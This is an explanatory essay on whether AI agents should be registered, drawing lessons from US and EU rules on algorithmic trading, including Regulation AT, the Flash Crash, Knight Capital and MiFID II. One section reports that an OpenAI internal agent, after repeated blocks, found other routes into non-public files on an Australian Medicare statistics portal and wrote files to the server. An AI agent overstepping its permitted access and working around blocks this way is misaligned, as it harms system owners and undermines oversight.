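# Registering autonomous AI agents: lessons from the rules on algorithmic trading

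## Automated trading, AI agents and what a register is for

Algorithmic trading is trading in which a computer program sets at least one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. It spread through the stock and futures markets from the 1980s, and by the 2010s regulators in the US and Europe wanted to know which firms were doing it. In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, proposed a rule called Regulation AT that would have made some of those firms register. It abandoned the plan in 2020. Since January 2018, MiFID II, the European Union's main law on trading in financial instruments, has required firms to tell regulators that they trade by algorithm and to test their systems.

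An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, running code or making payments, without a person choosing each step. Some proposals would put these agents, or the firms behind them, on an official register. Market regulators have already argued in detail over questions that a registration rule would raise, so the rules on algorithmic trading are a useful but imperfect precedent.

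### The path of an order

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something, say wheat or a stock index, on a later date at a price fixed today. Few traders take delivery. Most close out the contract before it falls due and collect or pay the difference in price.

An order for a US futures contract starts with a trading firm, which decides what to buy or sell. It then goes to a broker, known in US law as a futures commission merchant, which accepts the order and holds the customer's money. The broker passes the order to an exchange, where software called a matching engine pairs buyers with sellers. The firm, the broker and the exchange can each check the order and block it. According to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the agency's original proposal would have required risk controls at all three. Some traders also have direct electronic access, which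 lets them send orders to the exchange, in some cases without going through the broker's systems.

For most of the twentieth century, people did this work by shouting bids across a trading pit. Heath Tarbert, then the CFTC's chairman, wrote in a statement printed with the withdrawal notice that 96 percent of trading ran through electronic systems by 2020. *Preparing Financial Regulation for the Second Machine Age* (Scopino, 2015) recounts that CME Group, the largest operator of futures exchanges, announced in February 2015 that it would close most of its pits by that summer. According to the same article, a person needs about 400 to 500 milliseconds to see a signal and respond to it. The article also describes a company that spent an enormous amount tunnelling through the mountains of Pennsylvania to lay a straighter cable between Chicago and New Jersey, which saved its customers three milliseconds.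 Those customers practised high-frequency trading, the branch of algorithmic trading that relies on very fast connections and sends large numbers of messages.

Tarbert thought the change had been good for markets overall. The gap between buying and selling prices had narrowed, trading had become cheaper, and electronic exchanges stayed open through the Covid-19 lockdowns while the remaining trading floors had to close. But electronic trading also failed in ways that the pits never had, because people in a pit would have noticed something was wrong. A person could mistype an order and send it before anyone noticed (a "fat finger" error), or an automated system could flood a matching engine with messages until other traders could not get through.

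### The Flash Crash and Knight Capital

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, or roughly 9 percent, on the day. Frazier (2024), in *Selling Spirals*, puts the temporary loss at $1 trillion and attributes it to a few algorithms that "misread" the market and set off others.

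The joint report that the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, published that September gives a more detailed account. A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to make up 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts and then began trading them among themselves, which raised the volume and so made the program sell faster. In one 14-second stretch, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. An automatic five-second pause at the exchange halted the fall in the futures price. In the stock market, meanwhile, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent away from those of minutes earlier.

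Economists still argue over how much the big sell order mattered, and in 2015 US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with having manipulated the same futures contract that day. But in the official account no program malfunctioned, and that is the important point for the design of a register. Every firm's software, including the fund's, did what it had been set to do. The damage came from the combination, which no single firm could see.

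Knight Capital's failure was simpler. In the summer of 2012, the large US stockbroker installed new order-routing software on its servers. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held code Knight had stopped using years before, and the new software reused the switch that activated it. When the market opened on 1 August, the server began sending orders with no working check to tell it when to stop. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

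It was clear who was running the program, however, because Knight was a registered broker with a known address. Knight also had a legal duty to control its access to the market, and the SEC fined it $12 million for failing in that duty.

### What a register does

A register is a list of names with legal consequences. Compulsory registration is known as "the kingpin" of the Commodity Exchange Act, a phrase Scopino explains. The Act governs US markets in derivatives, which are contracts, such as futures, whose value depends on another asset. Registration makes it possible to identify who is acting as a market professional and attach legal duties to them. Under the Act, registrants undergo background checks and may have to pass proficiency tests, take ethics training and supervise the people who work for them.

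Registered brokers must also keep their books open to the CFTC's inspectors. An official investigating a market disruption can start from the firm's own files, without first having to work out which firm to ask or go to court for the records. A regulator that controls registration can also refuse or revoke it. For a company whose entire business is trading, that threat is probably a stronger deterrent than most fines.

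A legislator can choose one of these uses without the others. A bare list of names and addresses would identify people and do little else. Even a full register does not itself prevent mistakes. Knight was on one when a technician skipped a server. Registration helped afterwards. Before the event, it helped only to the extent that the duties attached to it led the firm to take more care, which in Knight's case they plainly had not.

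Registration is easily confused with notification and authorisation. Registration requires a person or firm to join an official list before acting. Commodity trading advisors, who give paid advice about derivatives, must register with the CFTC unless exempt. Notification is a weaker requirement, under which a firm must tell the regulator that it carries on an activity but does not need permission. Article 17 of MiFID II takes this approach to algorithmic trading. Authorisation is permission that the regulator grants only after a review, and the activity is unlawful without it. A company that wants to open a futures exchange in the United States must apply to the CFTC and satisfy it on a long list of points before trading begins.

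In practice, registration, notification and authorisation overlap. The CFTC can refuse to register an applicant who has, for example, a conviction for fraud, which makes registration much like authorisation. A notification duty can carry heavy obligations to test systems and keep records, as the European one does. It is therefore more useful to check whether a bill lets the regulator refuse applicants, and what happens to someone who goes ahead without telling it, than to rely on the bill's label.

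### From trading programs to AI agents

In 2015, before the current generation of AI, Gregory Scopino, a CFTC lawyer writing in a personal capacity, grouped trading systems with software that drove cars, flew drones and wrote news stories, and called all of it "artificial agents". Scopino expected such programs to take over the work of human advisers and brokers in the futures markets, whom the law already required to register. If programs replaced these people, the screening and duties that came with registration would be lost.

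Scopino proposed that Congress and the CFTC extend registration to persons who use automated trading systems and have trading privileges on an exchange or direct electronic access to one. Under the proposal, they would also set up an identification scheme for the systems and algorithms themselves. The registrant would still be a person or firm, who can take an ethics course and pay a fine, and the program would only get an identifier. The term "artificial agent" is broader than "AI agent" is today, because it includes software that follows fixed rules and pursues a goal only in a loose sense.

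That difference has shrunk within trading itself. *AI Governance in Algorithmic Trading* (Azzutti, 2024) sorts trading software into three generations. The earliest, from about 1980, followed "if/then" rules that experts wrote by hand, such as to buy when the price falls below a set level or to send the order to a particular exchange. Systems that learn patterns from data followed from about 2000, and deep learning, which uses large neural networks, from about 2010. The dates come from published research, and firms may have adopted the methods later. Reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts to the rewards and penalties that follow, most clearly resembles today's agents. A person sets the goal and the program works out how to reach it. Its makers may not be able to explain why it chose a given trade, which makes it harder to say who is liable when things go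 wrong.

Azzutti's *The Hare-Tortoise Race in Law & Technology*, a 2025 research summary, proposes bringing the approach of the EU's AI Act into financial markets, the opposite of modelling a register for AI agents on trading law. It finds that financial regulation has consistently trailed behind trading technology, and that the AI Act now sets more detailed duties for high-risk AI than Article 17(2) of MiFID II sets for trading algorithms. Much of the EU's detail on trading systems is in a separate regulation, RTS 6, so a comparison with Article 17(2) alone understates how detailed the trading rules are. Still, AI law can offer lessons for trading law only if the two subjects are alike, and in that case trading law can also offer lessons for AI law.

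The comparison between AI agents and trading algorithms rests partly on speed. AI agents do not work in microseconds, but they can take many steps in the time a supervisor needs to read about one, and they do so at night and in large numbers. The comparison also rests on delegation, since in both cases a person approves the goal or strategy and never sees most of the individual actions. A third similarity is the danger that programs that each work as intended will do harm together, as they did on 6 May 2010. Gary Gensler, a former chair of the SEC, has warned that a future financial crisis may be traced to a single AI model or data supplier on which many institutions relied. Frazier takes that warning seriously and points to smaller episodes, including one in 2024 when a typing error in an earnings report from Lyft, the ride-hailing company, led trading programs to push its shares up by 60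 percent. The economist Tyler Cowen disagrees with Gensler because he expects the number of models to grow and firms to profit from using different ones. Cowen may be right about trading firms, which make money by differing from one another. Most users of AI agents have no such incentive and will tend to pick whichever model is best or cheapest.

The comparison is weakest on where the systems operate, because an AI agent with a web browser can act anywhere on the web, while a trading program only sends, changes and cancels orders on an exchange. Those orders arrive through a broker or over a connection that the exchange has approved, so the exchange knows whose they are.

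### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent gained access to non-public files on an Australian government statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and wrote files to the server. An OpenAI research team had asked the agent, an internal model, to look into public spending on medicine, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). The agent ran into repeated blocks and looked for other ways to get the information. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" and said that the agent had reached only aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026).

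People disputed whether this was a hack. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that archived code from the site directed visitors to an address that required no login, so the agent may simply have gone where the site directed it. Three days later, OpenAI conceded in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed Australian government websites in unauthorised ways during internal training and evaluation. In an earlier email to Services Australia, the agency in charge, the company had gone further, saying that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. Both accounts can be true, because an agent can reach a site through an address that requires no login and still do things there that nobody has allowed.

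OpenAI told Services Australia about the breach 83 days after it happened. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) sets out a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, which place the breach between about four and five in the morning of 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff found the message in a routine sweep the following afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that by November the government was planning a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties".

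If a register had required the agent to carry an identifier that led back to OpenAI, Services Australia could have traced it the same morning, but only if someone had spotted the visit, and the timeline shows no Australian response before the email. A duty on registered firms to report incidents promptly to a named official would have addressed both the 29-day gap between OpenAI's internal record and its message, and the use of the wrong mailbox. It could not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI knew of the incident, unless the firm also had to monitor its agents as they ran. The agent was also an internal model, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products, so a register that firms had to join only when they released a product would not have listed it.

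## Why the US proposal to register algorithmic traders failed

Knight Capital was already a registered broker when its software failed in 2012, but many firms that traded US futures by algorithm had never registered with the CFTC, because they traded only their own money and had no customers. The agency spent seven years considering whether to require these firms to register, and decided not to.

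### From the concept release to the withdrawal

In September 2013 the CFTC published a concept release, which describes a problem and asks for views before an agency proposes a rule. In November 2015 all three sitting commissioners voted to propose Regulation AT. Firms that traded their own money by algorithm through direct electronic access would have had to register as "floor traders", a legal category dating from the trading pits. They would then have become "AT Persons", along with firms that traded by algorithm and had already registered with the CFTC for other reasons.

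The proposal would have required an AT Person to put pre-trade controls on its orders, test its systems, monitor them as they ran and send compliance reports to the exchanges. It would also have required a repository of the AT Person's source code, with a log of who made each important change, when and why. The law firm Morgan Lewis sets out these duties in *Farewell Reg AT, Hello Electronic Trading Principles* (2020). The CFTC could have inspected the code without a subpoena, which the recipient can contest.

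The proposal drew 54 comment letters. In June 2016 CFTC staff held a day-long roundtable with exchanges, banks, trading firms, a campaign group and ESMA, the EU markets authority, and 19 more letters followed. On 4 November 2016 the commissioners voted two to one to approve a revised version, the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), which made several concessions. Only firms above a minimum trading volume would have to register, and the commissioners themselves would have to approve any demand for source code. Firms could hand their pre-trade controls over to a broker, and a short annual certificate replaced the compliance reports. This version drew 27 letters.

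By then the agency was running out of time. The commissioners had voted four days before a presidential election and set the deadline for comment letters at 24 January 2017, four days after the new president took office. Timothy Massad, the chairman who had championed the rule, left with the old administration. J. Christopher Giancarlo, who had voted against the revision, became acting chairman and extended the deadline to May. Powell (2017) reported from an industry conference that by March the agency was "reconsidering all aspects" of the rule.

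The CFTC took no further formal step on the proposal until 25 June 2020, when its commissioners voted to withdraw it, with three Republicans in favour and two Democrats against. None of the five had been on the Commission in 2015. In its withdrawal notice, the CFTC also ruled out future proposals to make further classes of trader register, or to make traders hand over source code without a subpoena. Rostin Behnam, who dissented, called it "highly unusual" to hold a separate vote on withdrawing a proposal, particularly one that the Commission had issued unanimously.

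### The industry's case

The Futures Industry Association (FIA), whose members include banks, brokers, exchanges and trading firms, made the fullest case against the rule. FIA (2017) criticized the CFTC for focusing on who traded instead of what they did. It argued that any electronic order can disrupt a market, and that the risk does not depend on who sends the order or whether they are registered. FIA therefore wanted suitable controls on every electronic order and saw no need to single out a class of firms.

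The commissioners who withdrew Regulation AT also objected that it did not fit the purpose of registration, which in US futures law is largely to protect customers from the brokers who hold their money and the advisers who direct it. Tarbert, the chairman, said the rule would have registered firms that neither held customers' funds nor handled their orders. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because pit traders who dealt only for themselves had no customers either, and Congress had made them register in the early 1990s.

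FIA proposed attaching identifiers to orders instead of creating a register. The identifiers would show who sent each order and whether a person or a program generated it. Two large exchanges, CME and ICE Futures US, already had rules on this. FIA thought identifiers would be cheaper than registering people or algorithms, and easier to adapt as trading changed. They work in trading because an exchange can reject an order that lacks a proper identifier. Most websites could not reject an AI agent for lacking one, because they cannot reliably tell an agent's visit from a person's.

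Tarbert's main objection to the controls was that they would become outdated. The proposal listed the types of control that firms, brokers and exchanges must use, and the CFTC had drawn up that list in 2015. By 2020, futures volumes had risen by more than half and markets had gone through the highest volatility on record. FIA similarly objected to the testing rules because it thought fixed procedures for designing, testing and documenting software would force firms to abandon practices that suited them better, which might increase risk.

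Opponents also argued that the industry was already controlling the risks itself. An exchange that keeps breaking down will lose business, and a trading firm with a faulty program can lose its own money very quickly, as Knight did. FIA could point out that after CME introduced a tool to stop traders from accidentally buying from themselves, such trades fell from 0.093 percent of average daily volume in mid-2013 to 0.012 percent two years later. In FIA's 2013 survey, every trading firm that replied limited order size in some way. But these were the industry's own figures, and counting the firms that have a limit doesn't show whether any of them set it low enough to make a difference.

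Exchanges and trade associations also told the CFTC that it had badly underestimated the cost of the proposal, according to DSG's (2016) table of the first round of letters. Some of that cost would have come from third-party software, because a firm would have needed its supplier to certify that the product met the CFTC's standards. FIA expected this to require renegotiating licences across the industry. Suppliers might also refuse to certify a component when they did not know what a customer would connect it to. People who build AI agents from another company's model would face the same difficulty.

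The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, questioned in *The Potential Effects of Reg AT* whether there was a problem to solve. It objected that most of the disruptions the CFTC cited had happened in share markets, such as the one at the stockbroker Knight, or abroad, and that many came from human mistakes in programming and oversight. But Massad, in a speech in October 2015, had given evidence of dozens of significant disruptions in the futures and derivatives markets that the CFTC did regulate.

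### The case for the rule

Supporters thought the proposal was modest. Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition of more than 200 consumer, labour, civil rights and other organisations, called it a "basic minimum step" in *Comments on Regulation AT (Automated Trading)* (2016). The coalition found it striking that the CFTC had let its markets automate without requiring many of the traders to register. It pointed out that the proposal required firms to limit their orders but let them set the limits themselves. It also saw no reason to exempt small firms. Sarao, the London trader in the Flash Crash case, was a tiny operator, but the coalition believed he had played a real, though secondary, part in the crash.

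The coalition defended the source-code clause by comparing code with older kinds of records. If a broker emails an employee instructions for a trade, inspectors can read the email. A program is also a set of trading instructions, so the coalition argued that it belonged in the same books and records.

Massad argued for registration mainly because a few firms dominated the market. On the evening after the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union, the ten most active firms accounted for about 60 percent of trading in British pound futures. Massad wanted to make sure that traders of that size followed basic controls, and he thought it wrong that people who traded at human speed should be watched more closely than people who used machines. Registration would have given the CFTC direct authority over those firms, whereas under FIA's scheme it would have relied mainly on the exchanges.

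Better Markets (2017), a non-profit group founded after the 2008 financial crisis, described registration as "common sense". It regarded the 2015 text as groundwork that would let the CFTC learn who was trading and gather data for stronger rules later. It already wanted one rule that would have required every order to stay open for at least a second, which would have ended much high-frequency trading as firms then practised it. The industry therefore had reason to fear that registration would lead to stricter rules.

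The two sides disagreed about what sort of rule the proposal was. FIA and Giancarlo called it too prescriptive. Americans for Financial Reform called it essentially self-regulatory, and the CFTC had described its 2015 proposal as based on principles. Each was partly right, because the proposal was loose about the size of the limits and much more detailed about how firms should develop and test their software.

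Behnam's best evidence was a surge of electronic messages in Eurodollar futures, which traders use to bet on US dollar interest rates, in September and October 2019, after the rule had stalled. According to press reports he cited in his dissent from the withdrawal, the volume of data from that market rose tenfold. The exchange, part of CME, increased its penalties for excessive messaging and began to disconnect repeat offenders. Behnam thought the exchange had acted properly, but argued that a CFTC rule requiring message limits could well have prevented the surge.

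The episode partly supports both sides. The exchange acted, as the industry said exchanges would, but only after the messages had accumulated. The episode supports compulsory message limits more than it supports a register, because the exchange evidently knew which firms to penalise.

Dan Berkovitz, who also voted against the withdrawal, accepted that parts of Regulation AT "may have been a bridge too far". But he rejected the suggestion that it contained nothing of value, and thought the comments were worth returning to. The withdrawal notice's summary of the 54 comment letters was rather one-sided. It listed four kinds of opposition and no support, although Americans for Financial Reform and Better Markets had both written in favour.

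### Weighing the explanations

Industry groups still opposed the proposal after the CFTC narrowed it to cover fewer firms. Some commenters had expected the first draft to require thousands of firms to register, and the CFTC found their objections persuasive enough to add the minimum trading volume. FIA opposed the minimum itself as arbitrary. The Managed Funds Association (MFA), which represents hedge funds, wrote jointly with a sister association that the "underlying framework" was flawed and urged the CFTC to abandon the rule. These responses suggest that the number of firms covered, a common explanation for the proposal's failure, was not these groups' main worry.

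The source-code clause attracted far more anger. A trade journalist estimated in WatersTechnology's *CFTC Chief Counsel Petal Walker Discusses Reg AT's Source Code Proposal* that 90 to 95 percent of the rule had at least a fair amount of support, but that critics universally condemned this one part. Giancarlo (2016), in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo Regarding Supplemental Notice*, put it first among his reasons for voting no, although he normally voted to publish proposals for comment even when they raised serious concerns, and he credited the revision with narrowing the registration requirement. After the roundtable, at least one letter summarized by DSG (2016) advised the CFTC to scrap the clause and finish the less controversial parts.

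If source code had been the only real obstacle, the Commission's new majority could have followed that advice. But Brian Quintenz, a Republican who joined in 2017, soon declared the repository "D-E-A-D" in *Keynote Remarks of Commissioner Brian Quintenz before the Symphony Innovate 2017 Conference* (2017), and complained in the same speech that the revised rule was "still a registration scheme". FIA had taken a similar position from the start. According to Finextra's *FIA criticises scope of CFTC automated trading rules*, it told the CFTC in its first letter on the proposal to deal with risk controls first, software testing next and registration last, and only if necessary. The source-code clause probably lost the revision Giancarlo's vote and certainly gave opponents their best material, but they would have fought the register even without it.

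Cost is harder to judge, because the high estimates came from firms that would have had to pay and the low ones from the agency that wanted the rule. Most of the dispute was about testing, controls and paperwork. Registration itself would have cost little by comparison, but the CFTC had tied it to all the other duties, so objections to those duties also counted against registration.

The overlap with exchange controls did more damage to the proposal, and a concession by the CFTC increased that overlap. In 2016 the agency accepted the industry's suggestion that pre-trade controls should cover all electronic orders, including those entered by hand. This was sensible, but it weakened the case for a register. Both the broker and the exchange would now have checked an unregistered firm's orders, so the benefit of registering the firm was less obvious. Massad answered that the CFTC needed to supervise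 the biggest traders directly and see their records, but this was a narrower argument than the agency's original one.

After Massad left and the Commission's majority changed, supporters of the register no longer had the votes to pass it. The commissioners had approved the revised proposal before the 2016 election, although Quintenz described it as a "lame-duck" proposal made that December. That still left too little time to collect comments and issue a final rule before the administration changed. The delay was partly due to the breadth of the first draft, which the agency spent most of 2016 fixing. A narrower proposal might have become law in that time.

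FIA's advice to split the rule into separate parts is only partly useful to anyone drafting a register for AI agents. Following it would probably have produced risk controls sooner. But FIA put registration last, so it might never have come up for a vote.

### The Electronic Trading Risk Principles

On the day it withdrew Regulation AT, the CFTC proposed a replacement that applied to exchanges alone. The CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021) contains three requirements:

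1. An exchange must adopt rules for its traders to prevent, detect and mitigate market disruptions and system anomalies associated with electronic trading.
2. It must put all electronic orders through its own pre-trade controls for the same purpose.
3. It must promptly tell CFTC staff about any significant disruption to its trading platform, and explain the cause and the remedy.

The rule does not define "market disruption", but the CFTC's commentary describes it as an event that starts with a trader and significantly disrupts the exchange or other people's ability to trade on it. An exchange complies with the first two principles if its rules and controls are "reasonably designed" for their purpose, and the CFTC judges what is reasonable by an objective standard. When the CFTC proposed the principles, Morgan Lewis explained that a disruption alone would not put an exchange with reasonable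 rules in violation.

The commissioners adopted the final principles on 8 December 2020 by four votes to one, with Behnam dissenting (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2020). Exchanges had until 12 July 2021 to comply. The principles do not require trading firms to register or show anyone their code, and firms have to test their software only if an exchange's rules require it.

Better Markets (2020) said the text of the new principles was three sentences long and mostly repeated existing law. An older regulation already required exchanges to have controls that prevent and reduce price distortions and market disruptions. CME and ICE, which rarely agreed with Better Markets in this debate, also told the CFTC that the principles duplicated its existing rules. The CFTC replied that the older regulation dealt with price swings and trading halts, while the new principles also covered events such as a flood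 of messages that shuts other traders out.

Critics also doubted that exchanges would police their best customers. Better Markets pointed out that exchanges are profit-making companies that earn much of their revenue from automated trading. The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy (IATP) feared that competition would tempt exchanges to relax their controls. The CFTC answered that it regularly examines exchanges and can check whether they spend enough on compliance. As evidence that it could enforce such rules, it also cited a 2019 case in which it penalised the Options Clearing Corporation for breaking similarly general principles.

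Behnam (2020), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rostin Behnam Regarding Electronic Trading Risk Principles*, complained that the final rule differed from its proposed version by a single word and changed nothing in practice. On 20 April 2020, as the pandemic cut demand for oil, the price of one US crude oil futures contract fell by more than $39 in 20 minutes and settled at minus $37.63 a barrel. The fall triggered automatic safeguards of the type that Regulation AT had discussed. Behnam objected that the CFTC withdrew Regulation AT two months later, before its staff had had a meaningful chance to study how well the safeguards had worked.

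Commissioner Dan Berkovitz voted for the risk principles as a first step. In *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding Risk Principles for Electronic Trading* (2020), he described the first principle as perhaps the most useful, because it reaches trading firms indirectly through exchange rules. He expected that more detailed regulation would be needed unless exchanges and traders fully adopted the best practices.

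It is difficult to say how much the principles have achieved since 2021. Under the third, exchanges notify CFTC staff of disruptions, which should give the agency a record of them. But the principle does not require anyone to publish the notices, so outsiders cannot readily count them or see how the staff responded.

### The SEC's two attempts

The SEC later tried to bring more high-frequency trading firms under supervision and succeeded once, in August 2023, when it amended Rule 15b9-1. US law generally requires stockbrokers and dealers who trade beyond their own exchange to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for its members and inspects them. The old rule exempted firms that belonged to an exchange, had no customer accounts and earned no more than $1,000 a year from trading elsewhere. That limit did not count trades a firm made for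 itself through another broker, so some high-frequency firms could trade huge sums across the market without joining FINRA. The amendment removed the exemption, left only narrow ones, and gave firms until September 2024 to comply.

These firms had already registered with the SEC as brokers or dealers, and the statute already required them to join FINRA. The SEC only had to narrow an exemption it had written.

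US securities law requires "dealers" to register but not "traders", who also buy and sell for themselves but not as a regular business. In February 2024 the SEC voted three to two to widen the definition of a dealer. The new rule would have covered firms that regularly offered to both buy and sell the same security at or near the best prices, and firms that made their money mainly from the gap between their buying and selling prices or from payments by trading venues for supplying orders. It exempted anyone with less than $50 million in assets. The SEC estimated that up to 43 firms might have to register.

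MFA and other fund associations sued, as did two cryptocurrency groups. In November 2024 Judge Reed O'Connor of the federal district court in Fort Worth, Texas, struck the rule down in both cases. He held that the SEC had exceeded its powers because the new definition removed a distinction between dealers and traders that had stood for nearly a century. The SEC appealed in January 2025 and, under new leadership, dropped the appeal a month later.

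Regulation AT might have run into similar trouble if it had been adopted. It relied on the term "floor trader" to register companies whose staff had never worked on a trading floor. Such a plan has carried more legal risk since June 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. A legislature that wants a register of AI agents would do better to specify in the statute who must register than to leave an agency to stretch an old category.

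The CFTC has since moved further from detailed rules. In December 2024 its staff reminded registered firms that existing duties still applied when they used AI, but created no new ones. In September 2025 the agency withdrew a proposal on how brokers and swap dealers should prepare for technical failures and other disruptions, as FIA reported in *CFTC withdraws "duplicative and unnecessary" proposed rulemakings* (2025). Caroline Pham, then the acting chair, said that the CFTC's approach "should not be overly prescriptive". The industry had objected to Regulation AT for being too prescriptive.

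## How the EU rules have worked since 2018

When the CFTC withdrew Regulation AT in June 2020, firms that traded by algorithm in the European Union had been under similar duties for two and a half years. MiFID II requires these firms to notify regulators, and some also need authorisation, but it did not create a register of the kind the CFTC had planned. Germany had tried parts of the scheme first.

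### Germany's high-frequency trading law

The German parliament passed the High-Frequency Trading Act in February 2013. The Act required high-frequency traders to obtain authorisation and placed organisational duties on investment firms and fund managers that traded by algorithm, according to *High-frequency trading* (2013), a notice from BaFin, the German financial regulator.

Two managers from Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, and its derivatives exchange, Eurex, described the first months of Germany's rules in FIA's *Regulating automated trading* (2014). A high-frequency firm on Eurex needed a licence under the German Banking Act. In practice it needed an office in Germany, unless it already held a licence elsewhere in the EU. Exchanges had to charge for excessive messages and discourage firms from sending far more orders than they traded. From April 2014, every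 firm with a direct connection to an exchange also had to label each algorithm-generated order with a number identifying the algorithm. Several strategies can run on one machine, and several clients can trade under one member's code, so the numbers helped surveillance staff work out which program had caused a problem. FIA later proposed order identifiers to the CFTC as an alternative to registration, whereas Germany required both.

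The Act had a measurable drawback, which was that prices for the same shares on different exchanges moved further apart. Haferkorn (2017), in *High-Frequency Trading and its Role in Fragmented Markets*, found this by comparing the prices of large German companies' shares on Deutsche Börse and on a rival venue, Bats Chi-X Europe. Fast traders normally keep such prices close together by buying where a share is cheaper and selling where it is more expensive, so the wider gap suggests that they had become less active or less effective. The study does not show which part of the Act was responsible. The licence may have driven some firms away, as the two managers feared it would for firms from outside the EU, but the message charges would have discouraged the same kind of trading. The price gap also does not show whether the Act prevented any accidents, which was part of its purpose.

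### What MiFID II requires

ESMA's *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2021) is the fullest official assessment of the EU regime. Under Article 17 of MiFID II, an investment firm that trades by algorithm must notify the regulator in its home country and the regulator of each exchange where it trades as a member. It must also have controls that prevent its systems from sending erroneous orders or disrupting the market, and RTS 6 sets the detailed requirements. The home regulator can ask the firm to describe its strategies, limits, controls and tests, regularly or as needed, and can pass the answers to regulators elsewhere.

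Trading by algorithm does not in itself require authorisation, but most firms that do it need authorisation anyway because they handle clients' orders or belong to an exchange. A firm that traded only its own money could normally claim an exemption, but at the time of the review it lost the exemption if it had direct electronic access or met the legal test for high-frequency trading. Insurers, pension funds and some commodity companies did not need authorisation as investment firms. Those that traded by algorithm as members of an exchange still had to notify regulators and apply the same controls.

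Exchanges must keep enough capacity to handle surges in messages, provide facilities for testing algorithms, and be able to halt trading when prices move too sharply. They must also limit the ratio of orders to completed trades, as German exchanges already did.

### Who notified

ESMA collected figures from regulators in 18 countries for its review. They had received 246 notifications from firms based in their own country and 911 from firms trading on the exchanges they supervised. Germany's regulator received the most of both, with 81 and 288. Belgium's had received notifications from only two Belgian firms but from 58 firms that traded on the Belgian exchange.

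The second total is larger because a firm has one home regulator but may trade in many countries. ESMA concluded that the average firm was active on roughly four venues. This figure is approximate because a firm based outside the 18 countries, in Denmark for example, would appear in the second total but not the first. The country figures for exchanges add up to 872, not 911, and the review does not explain the difference.

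Three years after the rules took effect, ESMA warned that the notifications might not fully reflect the number of firms trading by algorithm. On the largest exchanges, typically between 42 and 60 percent of members had notified, while on some regional exchanges fewer than 10 percent had. Some of that variation must reflect real differences in algorithm use, since algorithms are more useful in busy markets, but some may come from firms that should have notified and did not. Regulators can't separate the two without an independent count of the firms trading by algorithm. Exchanges could provide one by checking the marks on incoming orders, but no such count exists for AI agents.

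Very few insurers, funds and commodity companies had notified regulators, and ESMA gave no reason. Probably not many had to, because the duty applies to members of an exchange and such companies usually trade through a broker. But some may not have realised that a law on investment firms applied to them. The same could easily happen with AI agents, because hospitals, retailers and universities may run them without thinking of themselves as AI companies.

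The authorisation rule for high-frequency traders had even less visible effect. National regulators told ESMA that they had not authorised any firm solely because of it. ESMA was not surprised, because a firm that depends on speed will almost certainly join an exchange or get direct electronic access, and so would already have needed authorisation. The rule also added a legal definition of high-frequency trading, which led to arguments about where to draw the line.

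Another gap was that firms providing direct electronic access had to tell regulators that they offered the service, but not who used it or how many users they had. ESMA proposed requiring an annual list of users. Most respondents to its consultation called this an unnecessary burden, saying regulators could already identify users from reports of completed trades. ESMA replied that those reports did not always identify the user, and kept its proposal.

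### What regulators did with the notifications

ESMA asked national regulators how and when firms notified them of algorithmic trading, and what information firms had to supply. It then proposed a standard form, which firms would also use to update earlier notifications. Most respondents welcomed the form because it would add no duties, while a few thought each regulator should be free to ask for what it needed.

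ESMA also wanted the law to require notification "without undue delay". MiFID II had set no deadline, and adding one meant amending the directive, whereas the form needed only a change to RTS 6. A legislature could settle both details at the start. A register of AI agents would go out of date much faster than a list of trading firms if nobody had to report changes by a fixed date.

The review's chapter on notifications covers powers, forms and timing. It does not report how often regulators used their power to ask for more information, or whether any notification led to an inspection. The evidence therefore shows that firms sent notifications, but does not show whether this improved supervision.

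### ESMA's verdict

ESMA concluded that the rules generally worked well and proposed no substantial revision. It relied largely on the replies to a consultation paper it had published in December 2020. The vast majority of respondents viewed the rules positively, and many pointed out that European markets had performed well during the turmoil at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

This is weak evidence, because many of the respondents were banks, trading firms and exchanges that had already paid to comply and had good reason to prefer rules they knew to new ones. Several asked ESMA to change nothing without a thorough analysis of costs and benefits. American exchanges also kept trading through the turmoil of 2020, although the CFTC had never adopted its proposed rule.

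High-frequency firms from outside the EU could trade on EU exchanges under whatever rules each member state chose to apply, if any. ESMA doubted that the regime could achieve its aims with this gap, because the danger comes from the technology, not the firm's location. It recommended requiring these firms to obtain authorisation unless their home country supervised them to an equivalent standard. It did so over the objections of most respondents, some of whom predicted that the firms would leave. ESMA answered that several member states already required some form of authorisation, apparently without driving them away.

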